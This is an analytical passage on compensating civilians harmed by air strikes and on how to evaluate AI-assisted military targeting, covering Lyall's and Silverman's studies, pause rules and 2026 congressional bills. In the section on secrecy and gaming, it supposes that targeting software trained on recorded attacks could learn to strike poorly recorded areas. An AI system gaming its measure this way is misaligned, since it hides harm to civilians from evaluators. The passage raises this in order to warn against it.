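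The livelihood explanation has been tested experimentally, though not on people harmed by a strike. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) ran a randomised trial of job training and cash transfers among 2,597 at-risk young people in Kandahar. Training alone improved their livelihoods only modestly. A single payment after a death may therefore affect a family's opinion of the army more than its ability to earn.

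American rules also limit what the military can acknowledge with a payment. Under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, foreigners can claim up to $100,000 for negligent or wrongful harm by US forces, but not for harm in combat. When a helicopter crew killed a man fishing on the Tigris in 2003, believing he was an insurgent, his family received $3,500 for his boat, which soldiers had failed to secure, and nothing for his death. For combat deaths, commanders can make discretionary "condolence" payments, or very similar ones called solatia, to express sympathy while explicitly not admitting fault. In Iraq, lawyers could offer up to $2,500 in solatia for a death.

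### Condolence payments in Iraq

Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, combined records of 4,046 condolence payments that Coalition forces made to Iraqi civilians from 2004 to 2008 with data on civilian harm and insurgent attacks. Local insurgent violence fell significantly after compensation, whether the victims received cash or help in kind. Silverman's preferred explanation is that payment gives civilians new information about the Coalition's intentions. A family that believed the soldiers didn't care whom they shot may change its mind after receiving a payment.

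The main weakness of linking payment records to attack data is that payments probably went more often to places where violence was already lower or falling. Gregory describes Iraqis who didn't know the payments existed, couldn't get to the office or couldn't gather evidence for a claim. A family on an insurgent-controlled road would have found all of this harder. Even an analysis that adjusted for recorded violence would miss a lawyer's private judgement that a town had become safe enough to visit.

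Payments also varied in ways that could provoke resentment. In Afghanistan in 2012, the military paid $5,000 for a dead son in Uruzgan province, about $2,450 in Nangarhar and $238 in Kandahar. Critics blame inconsistent procedures, while Gregory's interviews suggest that money was short. One former military lawyer told Gregory that he gave more to a widow with children than to a widower who could still work. That is a humane way to divide a small budget, but a widower who hears only the two amounts may conclude that the army placed a lower value on his wife's life. An average effect across 4,046 payments may therefore combine the effects of payments that calmed people and payments that insulted them.

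### Aid that arrived almost at random

The Afghan Civilian Assistance Program II allows a better comparison. Its staff investigated 1,061 incidents from 2011 to 2013, delivered aid after 592 of them and abandoned the other 469 cases. Jason Lyall's *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (2019) compares what the Taliban did next in places where aid was delivered and places where the case was abandoned.

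If cases went ahead or were abandoned almost at random, the abandoned cases show roughly what would have happened without aid. If staff had instead mostly helped villages they could reach safely, aid would have looked effective because those villages would have seen fewer attacks anyway. Aid would have looked harmful if staff had favoured the angriest villages.

Lyall tested this in the study's *Supplemental Online Appendix* (2019). Earlier Taliban attacks on the international forces did not predict approval, whether he counted them over a week or a year. Neither did a village's population, its distance from a base or the number of casualties. He also ran a placebo test on the two years before the program and found no significant difference in how violence had changed. However, staff approved aid after 80% of traffic accidents, 48% of air strikes and 33% of cases in which civilians had been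 caught in crossfire. Delivery was therefore close to random with respect to past violence, which is the most important condition, but not with respect to the kind of incident.

Attacks on international forces fell in the aided places relative to the others, by 0.3 in the first week, 3.9 over six months and 8.0 over a year. These places had averaged 41 attacks in the year before the incident, so the one-year reduction is about a fifth. Lyall also estimates 28 fewer attacks over two years, but this estimate is less reliable because it drops to 13 without the control variables and to 15 without the urban cases, and the military's attack data end too early to cover two years for every incident. The six-month estimate stays between 2.6 and 4.0 under similar changes, so it is the safest to use.

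The program covered people harmed by either side. A family hurt by a Taliban bomb could qualify if the bomb had been meant for a coalition convoy. Lyall could therefore test whether the effect of aid depended on who had caused the harm, which he did for incidents in which civilians died. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Incidents | Attacks over six months | Attacks over one year |
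|---|---|---|
| All 1,061 | 3.9 fewer (1.2 to 6.6 fewer) | 8.0 fewer (2.1 to 13.9 fewer) |
| Deaths in incidents that international forces initiated | 3.5 fewer (7.5 fewer to 0.5 more) | 1.6 fewer (8.1 fewer to 4.9 more) |
| Deaths in incidents that the Taliban initiated | 5.2 fewer (0.8 to 9.5 fewer) | 16.4 fewer (1.3 to 31.5 fewer) |

The evidence is weakest where a military compensates people it has harmed itself, which is the case that matters most to an evaluator of targeting. Aid may well have helped there too, since the group has only 227 incidents, which makes the interval wide, and the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant. But the overall result is not proof that paying the victims of one's own strikes prevents attacks. Air strikes make up only 130 of the 1,061 incidents, and Lyall gives no separate estimate for them.

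Aid may also have reduced attacks because goodwill led people to pass on more tips. That would fit the table better than the explanation that aid calms people who would otherwise take revenge on the coalition. If aid worked mainly by preventing revenge, it should have worked best after the coalition's own killings. Condra and colleagues had found no clear rise in Afghan violence after insurgents harmed civilians, so there was little revenge to prevent in those places, yet attacks fell there as well.

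Lyall found no fall in attacks on Afghan government forces or on civilians. Aid may have protected only the foreigners whom villagers associated with it, or attacks on these other groups may have been too rare to measure a change. A proportional fall in attacks on Afghan forces would have been about 0.8 over six months, which is at the edge of the margin of error.

### Aid that came before the strike

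Zhou and colleagues extended the map-based method of Papadogeorgou and colleagues and found that in Iraq, more insurgent attacks followed air strikes in places that had already received economic aid, and in places that had received more aid per person. Counterinsurgency theory predicts the opposite, because people who have gained a clinic or a paved road from the government's side should be more forgiving and more willing to inform.

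The study concerns how the effect of strikes varies with aid, so this result doesn't mean that aid causes attacks. In an invented example, an aided district has ten attacks a month without air strikes and 15 with them, while an unaided district has 16 without and 19 with. Strikes add five attacks in the aided district and three in the unaided one, although the aided district has fewer attacks with or without strikes.

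Zhou and colleagues did not assign the aid at random either. Commanders may have spent most where they expected trouble, and insurgents may have had more to attack where the aid went, such as project sites and the troops guarding them. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* points out that the method also depends on a correct model of where strikes fall. The method's margins of error are deliberately cautious, however, because researchers can only put an upper limit on the uncertainty.

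This result is compatible with Lyall's and Silverman's, because they studied help given to people after a particular injury, while Zhou and colleagues studied existing general spending. A village may regard a payment for a dead child as a kind of admission, and last year's road as irrelevant or even as a broken promise. A military that wants to reduce the later effects of its strikes has more reason to fund claims officers than to hope that earlier development projects have made people more forgiving.

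### Whether this would work in an AI-assisted campaign

The Afghan program's staff handled roughly 30 to 45 incidents a month. If 3% of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran harmed civilians (the same invented rate used earlier), there would have been about 405 incidents in 38 days, a rate of about 320 a month. Central Command would have had to handle them with the few civilian-harm staff left after the cuts.

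Compensation is difficult because the payer must establish who died and then find the relatives, not because of the cost. Gregory cites an average payment of $3,426 for a death in one set of Afghan records. At that rate, compensating for all 153 civilian deaths in the Pentagon's count for 2025 would cost about $524,000. Software could help match claims with strikes, but it can't deliver money to relatives in a country where the paying army has no office and the government might arrest them for accepting it.

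Compensation and aid would also work differently after strikes by an air force that bombs from a distance. In Afghanistan and Iraq, soldiers lived near the people they paid, so villagers could return the goodwill by reporting a bomb, and the attacks Lyall counted were on those soldiers. A distant air force has no patrols for villagers to protect, so any benefit would have to come through weaker recruitment or less public support for a government's retaliation. None of the three studies measured recruitment or public support for retaliation.

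Silverman's explanation may apply in more settings than the payments do. If people respond to information about intentions, a prompt and specific public admission could have some effect even if nobody visits the village. The military would need to name the place and the dead, and explain what it had changed. It is doubtful that this would work for the four-hundredth incident. An apology is believable partly because it implies that the mistake was unusual, and a family could reasonably ask why the same software is still choosing targets.

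### What a payment record adds

An evaluator can study redress only if somebody records it alongside the strike. The record should give the dates of the claim, decision and payment; the amount; the form of help; the wording of any apology; and the reason for each refusal. The Afghan payment files that reporters obtained gave little more than the province, the victim and the sum. A coalition spokesperson admitted that any total she gave would be a guess.

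Knowing the dates of strikes and payments helps analysts avoid crediting payments with calm that came before them. If officers can deliver money only where the first month after a strike stays quiet, every village that receives a payment will have had a calm first month, and the payments will appear to have caused it. Analysts can remove most of this bias by counting attacks only from the day the money arrives and comparing paid villages with unpaid ones that had been equally calm until then.

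Records of refused and abandoned claims are as useful as records of paid ones. Lyall's comparison group consisted entirely of cases that staff had dropped. Claims can also reveal strikes whose harm the military missed, but only if the office keeps claims it can't match to military records. In Iraq, lawyers checked claims against an incident database that soldiers had often filled in wrongly or not at all. A review of 490 claims found that lawyers had rejected credible witness accounts because the database had no entry for the event. When an office rejects unmatched claims, its list of approved payments mostly repeats what the military already knew, so it can't serve as an independent second list for estimating missed deaths.

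### Redress as a tactic

Gregory objects to judging payments by their effect on violence. He argues that the payments were never mainly humanitarian, and that the military used them as a "weapons system" to protect its mission from the consequences of killing civilians. The military used similar language itself in an army handbook on the subject, titled *Commander's Guide to Money as a Weapons System*, which opened with Petraeus calling money "my most important ammunition in this war". Gregory thinks using money this way treats bereaved people as a means to an end, and so continues to devalue them. Emily Gilbert, another critic he discusses, adds that payments without legal liability may help soldiers escape responsibility. A US brigadier general whom Gregory interviewed strongly rejected the suggestion that the military paid people to avoid investigating war crimes.

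The reply is that a payment can be owed whatever its effect on violence. The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward argues that civilians are owed compensation even when the attack that harmed them was proportionate. Amanda Carroll and Marcus Schulzke similarly hold that armies have a duty to compensate people they harm in lawful and morally permissible attacks. They accept that money can seem to cheapen a life or to buy off guilt. On this view, the duty to pay remains even if the payment has a useful side effect, just as a shop still owes a refund that also helps it keep customers.

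Given Lyall's results, the two positions lead to different decisions. A commander who cared only about reducing attacks might look at the one-year estimates and spend most of the budget on the Taliban's victims, where aid seemed to prevent more violence, and little on the families his own forces had bereaved. A commander who believed he owed compensation would pay those families first. The decisions would differ even more in a distant air campaign, where there is almost no tactical reason to pay but any duty to do so is unchanged.

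If families are owed compensation, researchers could not fairly withhold it from a random half of them to study its effects. They could randomise the order of payment when a backlog means some families have to wait anyway, or compare payments delivered with a personal apology to payments sent with a letter. Such trials could show how best to pay families, but whether to pay them would still be a question of ethics and law.

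## Using the estimates to judge a targeting system

An evaluator who has estimated how many attacks a program's strikes prevent, and how many they provoke, can set one against the other and judge whether the program helped. This example uses invented numbers, because nobody has such estimates for strikes that AI helped select. Over one season, an air force with a targeting program carries out 300 strikes that its analysts would not have proposed without it. The evaluator estimates the effects of those extra strikes over the following year:

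| | Per extra strike (95% range) | All 300 strikes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 30 | 6 to 54 |
| Attacks provoked | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) | 36 | 0 to 72 |
| Net change in attacks | 0.02 more | 6 more | 37 fewer to 49 more |
| Civilians the strikes killed | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) | 27 | 18 to 39 |

The number of attacks prevented could be wrong by 24 in either direction, and the number provoked by 36. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to be at their worst together, so the margin for the net figure is smaller than their sum:

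√(24² + 36²) ≈ 43

That gives a range from 6 − 43 = −37 to 6 + 43 = 49.

The errors often won't be independent. If an insurgent offensive happened to begin that season, the evaluator might overestimate the attacks provoked and underestimate the attacks prevented. In the worst case, the margins would add up to 60, and the range would run from 54 fewer attacks to 66 more. If poor reporting made both figures too low, the errors would partly cancel, and the range could be as narrow as six fewer to 18 more, which still includes zero.

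So nobody can tell from this account whether the 300 strikes made attacks more or less common. Taken at face value, the figures imply about a 61% chance that attacks increased. The evaluator knows something about each effect separately and can be fairly sure that the strikes prevented some attacks. But the two effects are similar in size, so the difference between them is small, and it is uncertain because both estimates are. To show that a net increase of six was real, the evaluator would have to reduce the margin of error from 43 to less than six. Margins of error usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take about 50 times as much data.

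Not knowing whether strikes increase or reduce attacks is different from finding that they have no effect. The data fit both 37 fewer attacks, which would be a real success, and 49 more, which would be a serious failure.

The 27 civilian deaths have their own line because an investigator can establish them without estimating what would have happened otherwise. If the evaluator added them to the estimated change in deaths from later attacks, a reduction that may not have happened could cancel out known deaths.

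Counting attacks also gives a truck bomb the same weight as a burst of rifle fire. Suppose the 30 prevented attacks would have killed two people each, and the 36 provoked ones killed one person for every two attacks. The strikes then prevented 60 deaths and led to 18, so there were 42 fewer deaths from attacks even though the number of attacks rose by six. An evaluator should therefore report both the number of later attacks and the deaths they caused.

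A commander's decision based on such an account depends on the burden of proof. The program stays in use if somebody must first show that it increases attacks, but its extra strikes stop if they need evidence that they reduce attacks. Requiring that evidence seems better here, since the strikes killed about 27 civilians and nobody can demonstrate that they reduced attacks. The account could still leave out other reasons for the strikes, such as destroying missiles or holding a town.

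### How much data a verdict needs

A sceptical commander might ignore the estimates for each strike and just count attacks in two equal periods, one before the program arrived and one after. Even if nothing else changed between them, the counts would differ by luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a change that isn't there (5% significance) and a 20% risk of missing a real one (80% power). If attacks happen independently of one another, the number needed in the first period is roughly

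baseline attacks = 7.85 × (2 + r) ÷ r²

where r is the proportional rise to detect and 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks. For a 20% rise, that is 7.85 × 2.2 ÷ 0.04, or about 430 attacks. The average Iraqi district in Condra and Shapiro's data had seven attacks a week, so it would take more than a year to record 430, and another year to see whether the number had risen.

Attacks also set off other attacks, so their number varies more than it would if they were independent. If each attack leads to an average of 0.5 more, the variance is about four times as large and the baseline has to be about 1,700 attacks. An evaluator also needs a comparison area to deal with confounding, which roughly doubles that requirement.

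Small effects are much harder to detect. If the area in the worked account normally has 100 attacks a season, six more is a 6% rise. Detecting it would take about 4,500 baseline attacks, which is 45 seasons in that area or one season in 45 similar areas.

The same standards give very different answers for other questions about a system:

| Question | Difference to detect | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
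| Does the software recognise tanks as well as analysts do? | 60% against 84% correct | About 50 images each |
| Does a smaller share of its strikes harm civilians? | 3% against 5% | About 1,500 strikes each |
| Did later attacks rise? | 20% more | About 430 baseline attacks |
| Did later attacks rise? | 6% more | About 4,500 baseline attacks |

The tank figures are real results from early testing of Maven, reported in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Militaries have a practical reason to measure classification accuracy, since they can determine it in an afternoon of testing. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a command would reach 1,500 strikes within a week but would need far longer to find out which of them had harmed civilians.

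### When to use the account

Before a system is first used, testers can forecast its later effects. They can run it on data from an old campaign, count the targets of each kind it would have nominated, and multiply those counts by the effects found in earlier wars. The forecast will be very uncertain, but it may show that the result depends mostly on the number of strikes. Testers can also set the time horizons, the comparison group and the criteria for failure in advance.

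The Pentagon's operational testing office would be a natural place for this work, but the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

During a campaign, a command has to rely on measures that change quickly, such as civilian deaths, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, and tip-offs in the first fortnight. Good results on these don't guarantee fewer attacks next year. But a command that sees reviewers catching half as many mistakes as last month can act without waiting for an estimate of recruitment.

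Contract renewals are far enough apart for evaluators to use three-month and one-year counts of later attacks. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which is meant to secure its long-term funding, while investigators were still examining the strike on the school at Minab. A renewal could require the company to store the scores its system gave to rejected targets and to let evaluators withhold a new version's output in some districts. Paying the company according to later attacks would be unfair, because commanders decide what to strike. Paying it by the number of targets nominated would be worse, because it would earn more by nominating more targets.

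Public reporting can be even slower. The Pentagon's report for 2025 appeared sixteen months after the strikes. A report that late could include a count of what followed the strikes within a year, with separate figures for those that began as software nominations.

### Rules for pausing a system

Brian Hudson proposes a faster mechanism in the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of what the system did. Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" that some software teams set. If a service fails more often than the agreed limit, the team releases nothing new until it has found and fixed the cause. Hudson also cites Red Cross advice to re-test or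 suspend military AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

With the invented rates used earlier for mistakes like the one at Minab, a campaign as large as the one in Iran would have a 74% chance of at least one such mistake without the software and a 93% chance with it. Treating the first disaster as proof against the program would therefore usually condemn it whether or not it was at fault. But the pause and review that Hudson wants can be justified without such proof. If a stale record caused the disaster, the database may contain a hundred more like it, and a few days of checking could find them.

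An error budget, as engineers use the term, would use a rate. Suppose a command carries out 300 strikes a day and has agreed that no more than 3% may harm civilians, or 63 a week. If it pauses the system whenever the weekly count reaches 80, a true rate of 3% will cause a pause by chance in about one week in 50. If the true rate rises to 4%, the chance of a pause in any given week will be about 70%.

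Both kinds of trigger depend on someone discovering the harm. Over 38 days of the Iran campaign, Central Command linked one allegation of civilian harm to an American strike. A 3% budget would have allowed about 400 strikes that harmed civilians, so by its own count the command was far below the limit. A rule based on official findings would also give commands a reason not to look for harm. Hudson's phrase "credible evidence" could cover reports from outside the military if the rule explicitly included them and assigned someone other than the command to judge them.

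The harm a pause could do depends on the mission. In the worked account, suspending the 300 extra strikes would change the expected number of attacks very little. Suspending software that helps crews find missile launchers could lead to the deaths of people those missiles were about to hit. Hudson limits a pause to comparable missions, which partly addresses this problem, since a mistake about a fixed building needn't stop the tracking of moving launchers.

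### Designing for less harm

Few published proposals try to assess the effects of military AI on civilians in a structured way. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) offers a formal model, but the AI system in it is the target of the attack. The model describes the expected damage by its duration, spread, severity and likelihood, and by the kind of force that causes it. The paper demonstrates the model on one invented case, in which a state uses malware against an enemy's decision-support system that shares computing equipment with civilian hospitals.

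An evaluator of targeting software could borrow the model's division of effects into short, medium and long term, and its method of tracing each warning to the figures that triggered it. The evaluator would need to be more careful with the thresholds. One rule calls for measures to reduce harm when severe damage is at least 75% likely, so it would not flag a strike with a 30% chance of killing 100 people, even though the expected toll is 30 deaths. The evaluator would also have to add recruitment and retaliation, because the civilian effects that Maathuis and Cools describe, such as injuries, destroyed data and interrupted services, are direct or reverberating harm.

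CNA's researchers started from the harm and asked what software could do about it. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand real incidents and suggested four uses to begin with:

- Alerting crews when people walk into the target area while the crew is concentrating on the target.
- Comparing new images with those behind the collateral-damage estimate, to catch changes such as extra cars outside a house.
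- Warning that the vehicle a crew is now following is not the one it started with.
- Recognising protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof. Australia's forces had already tested this in the field.

Each of these tools could be tested in the usual way, by counting correct alerts and false alarms. They would affect later violence only by preventing civilian harm, so their effect on it is as uncertain as the link between that harm and later attacks. Preventing civilian deaths is reason enough to use them, whatever their effect on later violence. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no militaries trying to field tools chosen to prevent civilian harm.

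An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting as of July was that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If the Pentagon's findings confirm that, a better alert would not have saved the school unless it could also have delayed approval of the strike. Evaluators should record whether each alert was correct and what people did in response.

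### Bills in Congress

Five US senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security compared them and found that the bills share provisions on keeping humans in charge, training operators, testing systems, recording failures and banning a few uses. None systematically requires assessments of the civilian harm that AI contributes to, and none covers reviews after a strike.

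Some provisions in the new bills would still help an evaluator. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would make the military keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained people. Judging by the early tank tests, Maven would have failed that standard, although it is a decision-support system and the waiver concerns autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill calls for continuous monitoring, but Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, reports that it would not restrict semi-autonomous systems. The magazine also reports that some experts thought workarounds in the new bills could make them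 ineffective.

The provisions most likely to become law are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require covered systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The records would be more useful for judging a system by the later effects of its strikes, because the repository would omit the ordinary strikes that an evaluator needs for comparison. It would also omit a strike that destroyed a correctly identified target but provoked ten attacks.

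The House version would make the Pentagon rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons to cover software that recommends targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change."

| Proposal | What it would give an evaluator | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
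| Senate committee's defence bill | Target-selection records, failure repository, realistic testing | Approved in committee, then blocked on the Senate floor; a joint text was due |
| House defence bill | Audit and traceability rules for software that recommends targets, incident reports | Passed the House; a joint text was due |
| Kelly's bill | Records of targeting decisions | Introduced in June; the committee's bill took in much of it |
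| Slotkin's bill | Error rates compared with people's | The committee's bill adopted its bans but dropped the waiver, and apparently the comparison with it |
| Hudson's pause rule | Independent reviews and public explanations after grave harm | Proposed in a commentary |

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill 18–9 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House passed its own 216–212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, accused the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, of keeping the Senate bill off the floor in July (Office of Senator Roger Wicker 2026, *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA*). By 4 December the two chambers' leaders were close to releasing a joint text, according to a Bloomberg report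 relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It was not yet known whether the targeting provisions had survived.

Just Security points out that none of the proposals deals with the number of strikes. In the worked account, all the later attacks and civilian deaths come from strikes that would not have happened at the slower pace. A system could pass every required test and still lead to those attacks and deaths.

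Lawmakers have also asked questions, mostly about human control. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked officials whether AI was helping to choose targets in Iran and how far people were involved before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. Hegseth told the same committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reported. That answer is about who approves a strike, but it would be more useful to learn how many of the 13,500 strikes began with a target nominated by software, and how often those strikes harmed civilians compared with the rest. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn published *Questions for Congress* (2026), a set of questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

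### Whether the estimates come too late

A three-month count of what followed the first strikes on Iran would have ended about seven weeks after the last strike, too late to guide anyone choosing targets. Reviews during a campaign therefore have to use quicker measures than counts of later effects.

The software stays in use after the campaign ends. Iran was still attacking US forces in late November, and Maven now has long-term funding, so an estimate finished in the summer could have influenced a threshold, an update or a contract. A commander who acts without waiting for evidence is also assuming something about later effects, usually that they are zero or favourable.

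In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be so different. The Pentagon says its Action Plan on civilian harm is suitable for both. Deptula's doubt does apply to the evidence, since nearly all the estimates of provoked attacks come from insurgencies. A state with conscription doesn't need recruits angered by strikes on their relatives. But escalation would matter more in a war with a state like China, and one misjudged strike could have larger consequences than months of roadside bombings. An evaluator would need to measure different effects, with far less data about them.

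### Secrecy and gaming

Outsiders can't check an account that depends on secret strike records. Just Security describes a mistaken strike on a civilian car after which the military withheld even the investigation report because it was classified. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy that learned a program's decision threshold, or which signs raise a score, could hide its fighters better and perhaps make civilians look like them.

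Congress could give cleared inspectors the full records and have them publish only totals and ranges. The military could give the inspectors its analysis plan beforehand and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had chosen the time horizon after seeing the result. They would still have to trust the inspectors about the underlying data.

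People may also manipulate whatever measure they are judged by, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In the worked account, the strikes provoke 36 attacks. If the press and patrols record 90% of them, the evaluator sees about 32. If the same strikes take place in remote valleys where only 30% are recorded, the evaluator sees about 11, and the program appears to have become about three times safer. Officers might choose poorly recorded areas deliberately, but software trained to minimise recorded attacks after strikes could learn to favour them without anyone intending it.

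For that reason, developers shouldn't train a targeting program on the figures that evaluators use to judge it. The people who count attacks shouldn't work for the command, and they should check a random sample of places more thoroughly. Some gaming would remain, but militaries already reward speed and the number of targets, which can also be gamed.

An armed group can also manipulate the measure. If it knows that attacks after a strike will count against the software that harmed it, it has a reason to stage attacks soon after strikes. This is a good argument against any rule that automatically switches a system off when later attacks reach a certain number. It is a much weaker argument against a limit on civilian deaths, because an armed group can influence that number only by endangering civilians, which the law already forbids.

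### Who is responsible for retaliation

If a militia shoots villagers after an air strike, counting those deaths in an evaluation of the air force's targeting software may seem to shift blame away from the militia, which chose to kill them.

The account records causes, however, so an evaluator can include an effect without blaming anyone for it. Commanders routinely do this when they reinforce a base because they expect reprisals. Deterrence depends just as much on the enemy's choices, so if the 30 attacks prevented include some that people decided against, the 36 provoked should be counted too.

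The militia can also be fully to blame while the air force is at fault for ignoring a pattern of such shootings.

Threats of a massacre are harder to deal with, because they work only if the air force treats the threatened deaths as a reason not to strike. A government might reasonably decide never to let such threats stop an attack, even when calling it off would save lives in the short term. Estimates of what will follow a strike can help a government make that decision, but they aren't enough on their own.

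### Civilians who cannot strike back

The most serious objection is moral. If an evaluator weighs civilian deaths only by the attacks they provoke, the deaths of people who cannot retaliate do not count. Suppose every ten civilian deaths lead to five later attacks in an armed district and none in a disarmed one. A program that minimised later attacks would move its strikes to the disarmed district, even if they killed 14 civilians there instead of ten.

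In Afghanistan, the rise in attacks after international forces harmed civilians came almost entirely from Pashtun areas, so a score based only on later attacks would penalize a targeting system for killing Pashtun civilians but hardly at all for killing other Afghans. In Chechnya, attacks fell by 24% in villages that Russian gunners had shelled at random, so the same score would count that shelling as a success.

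Keeping civilian deaths on a separate line helps, but a hurried reader may still trade one line against the other. A stronger safeguard is for the military to first rule out every option that breaks the law or exceeds its limit on civilian harm, and only then use later effects to choose among the rest. A forecast of prevented attacks, however large, could not justify an exception to the limit.

Arguments about retaliation have protected civilians. McChrystal and Petraeus restricted air strikes in Afghanistan largely because they believed that civilian deaths were losing them the war, and more people probably survived as a result. But this kind of protection ends if commanders stop believing that civilian deaths hurt their war effort. Mukaigawara and colleagues found no sign in Iraq that hitting civilian buildings led to more attacks within ten days, and a commander with no other reason for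 restraint could have taken that finding as permission to hit them.
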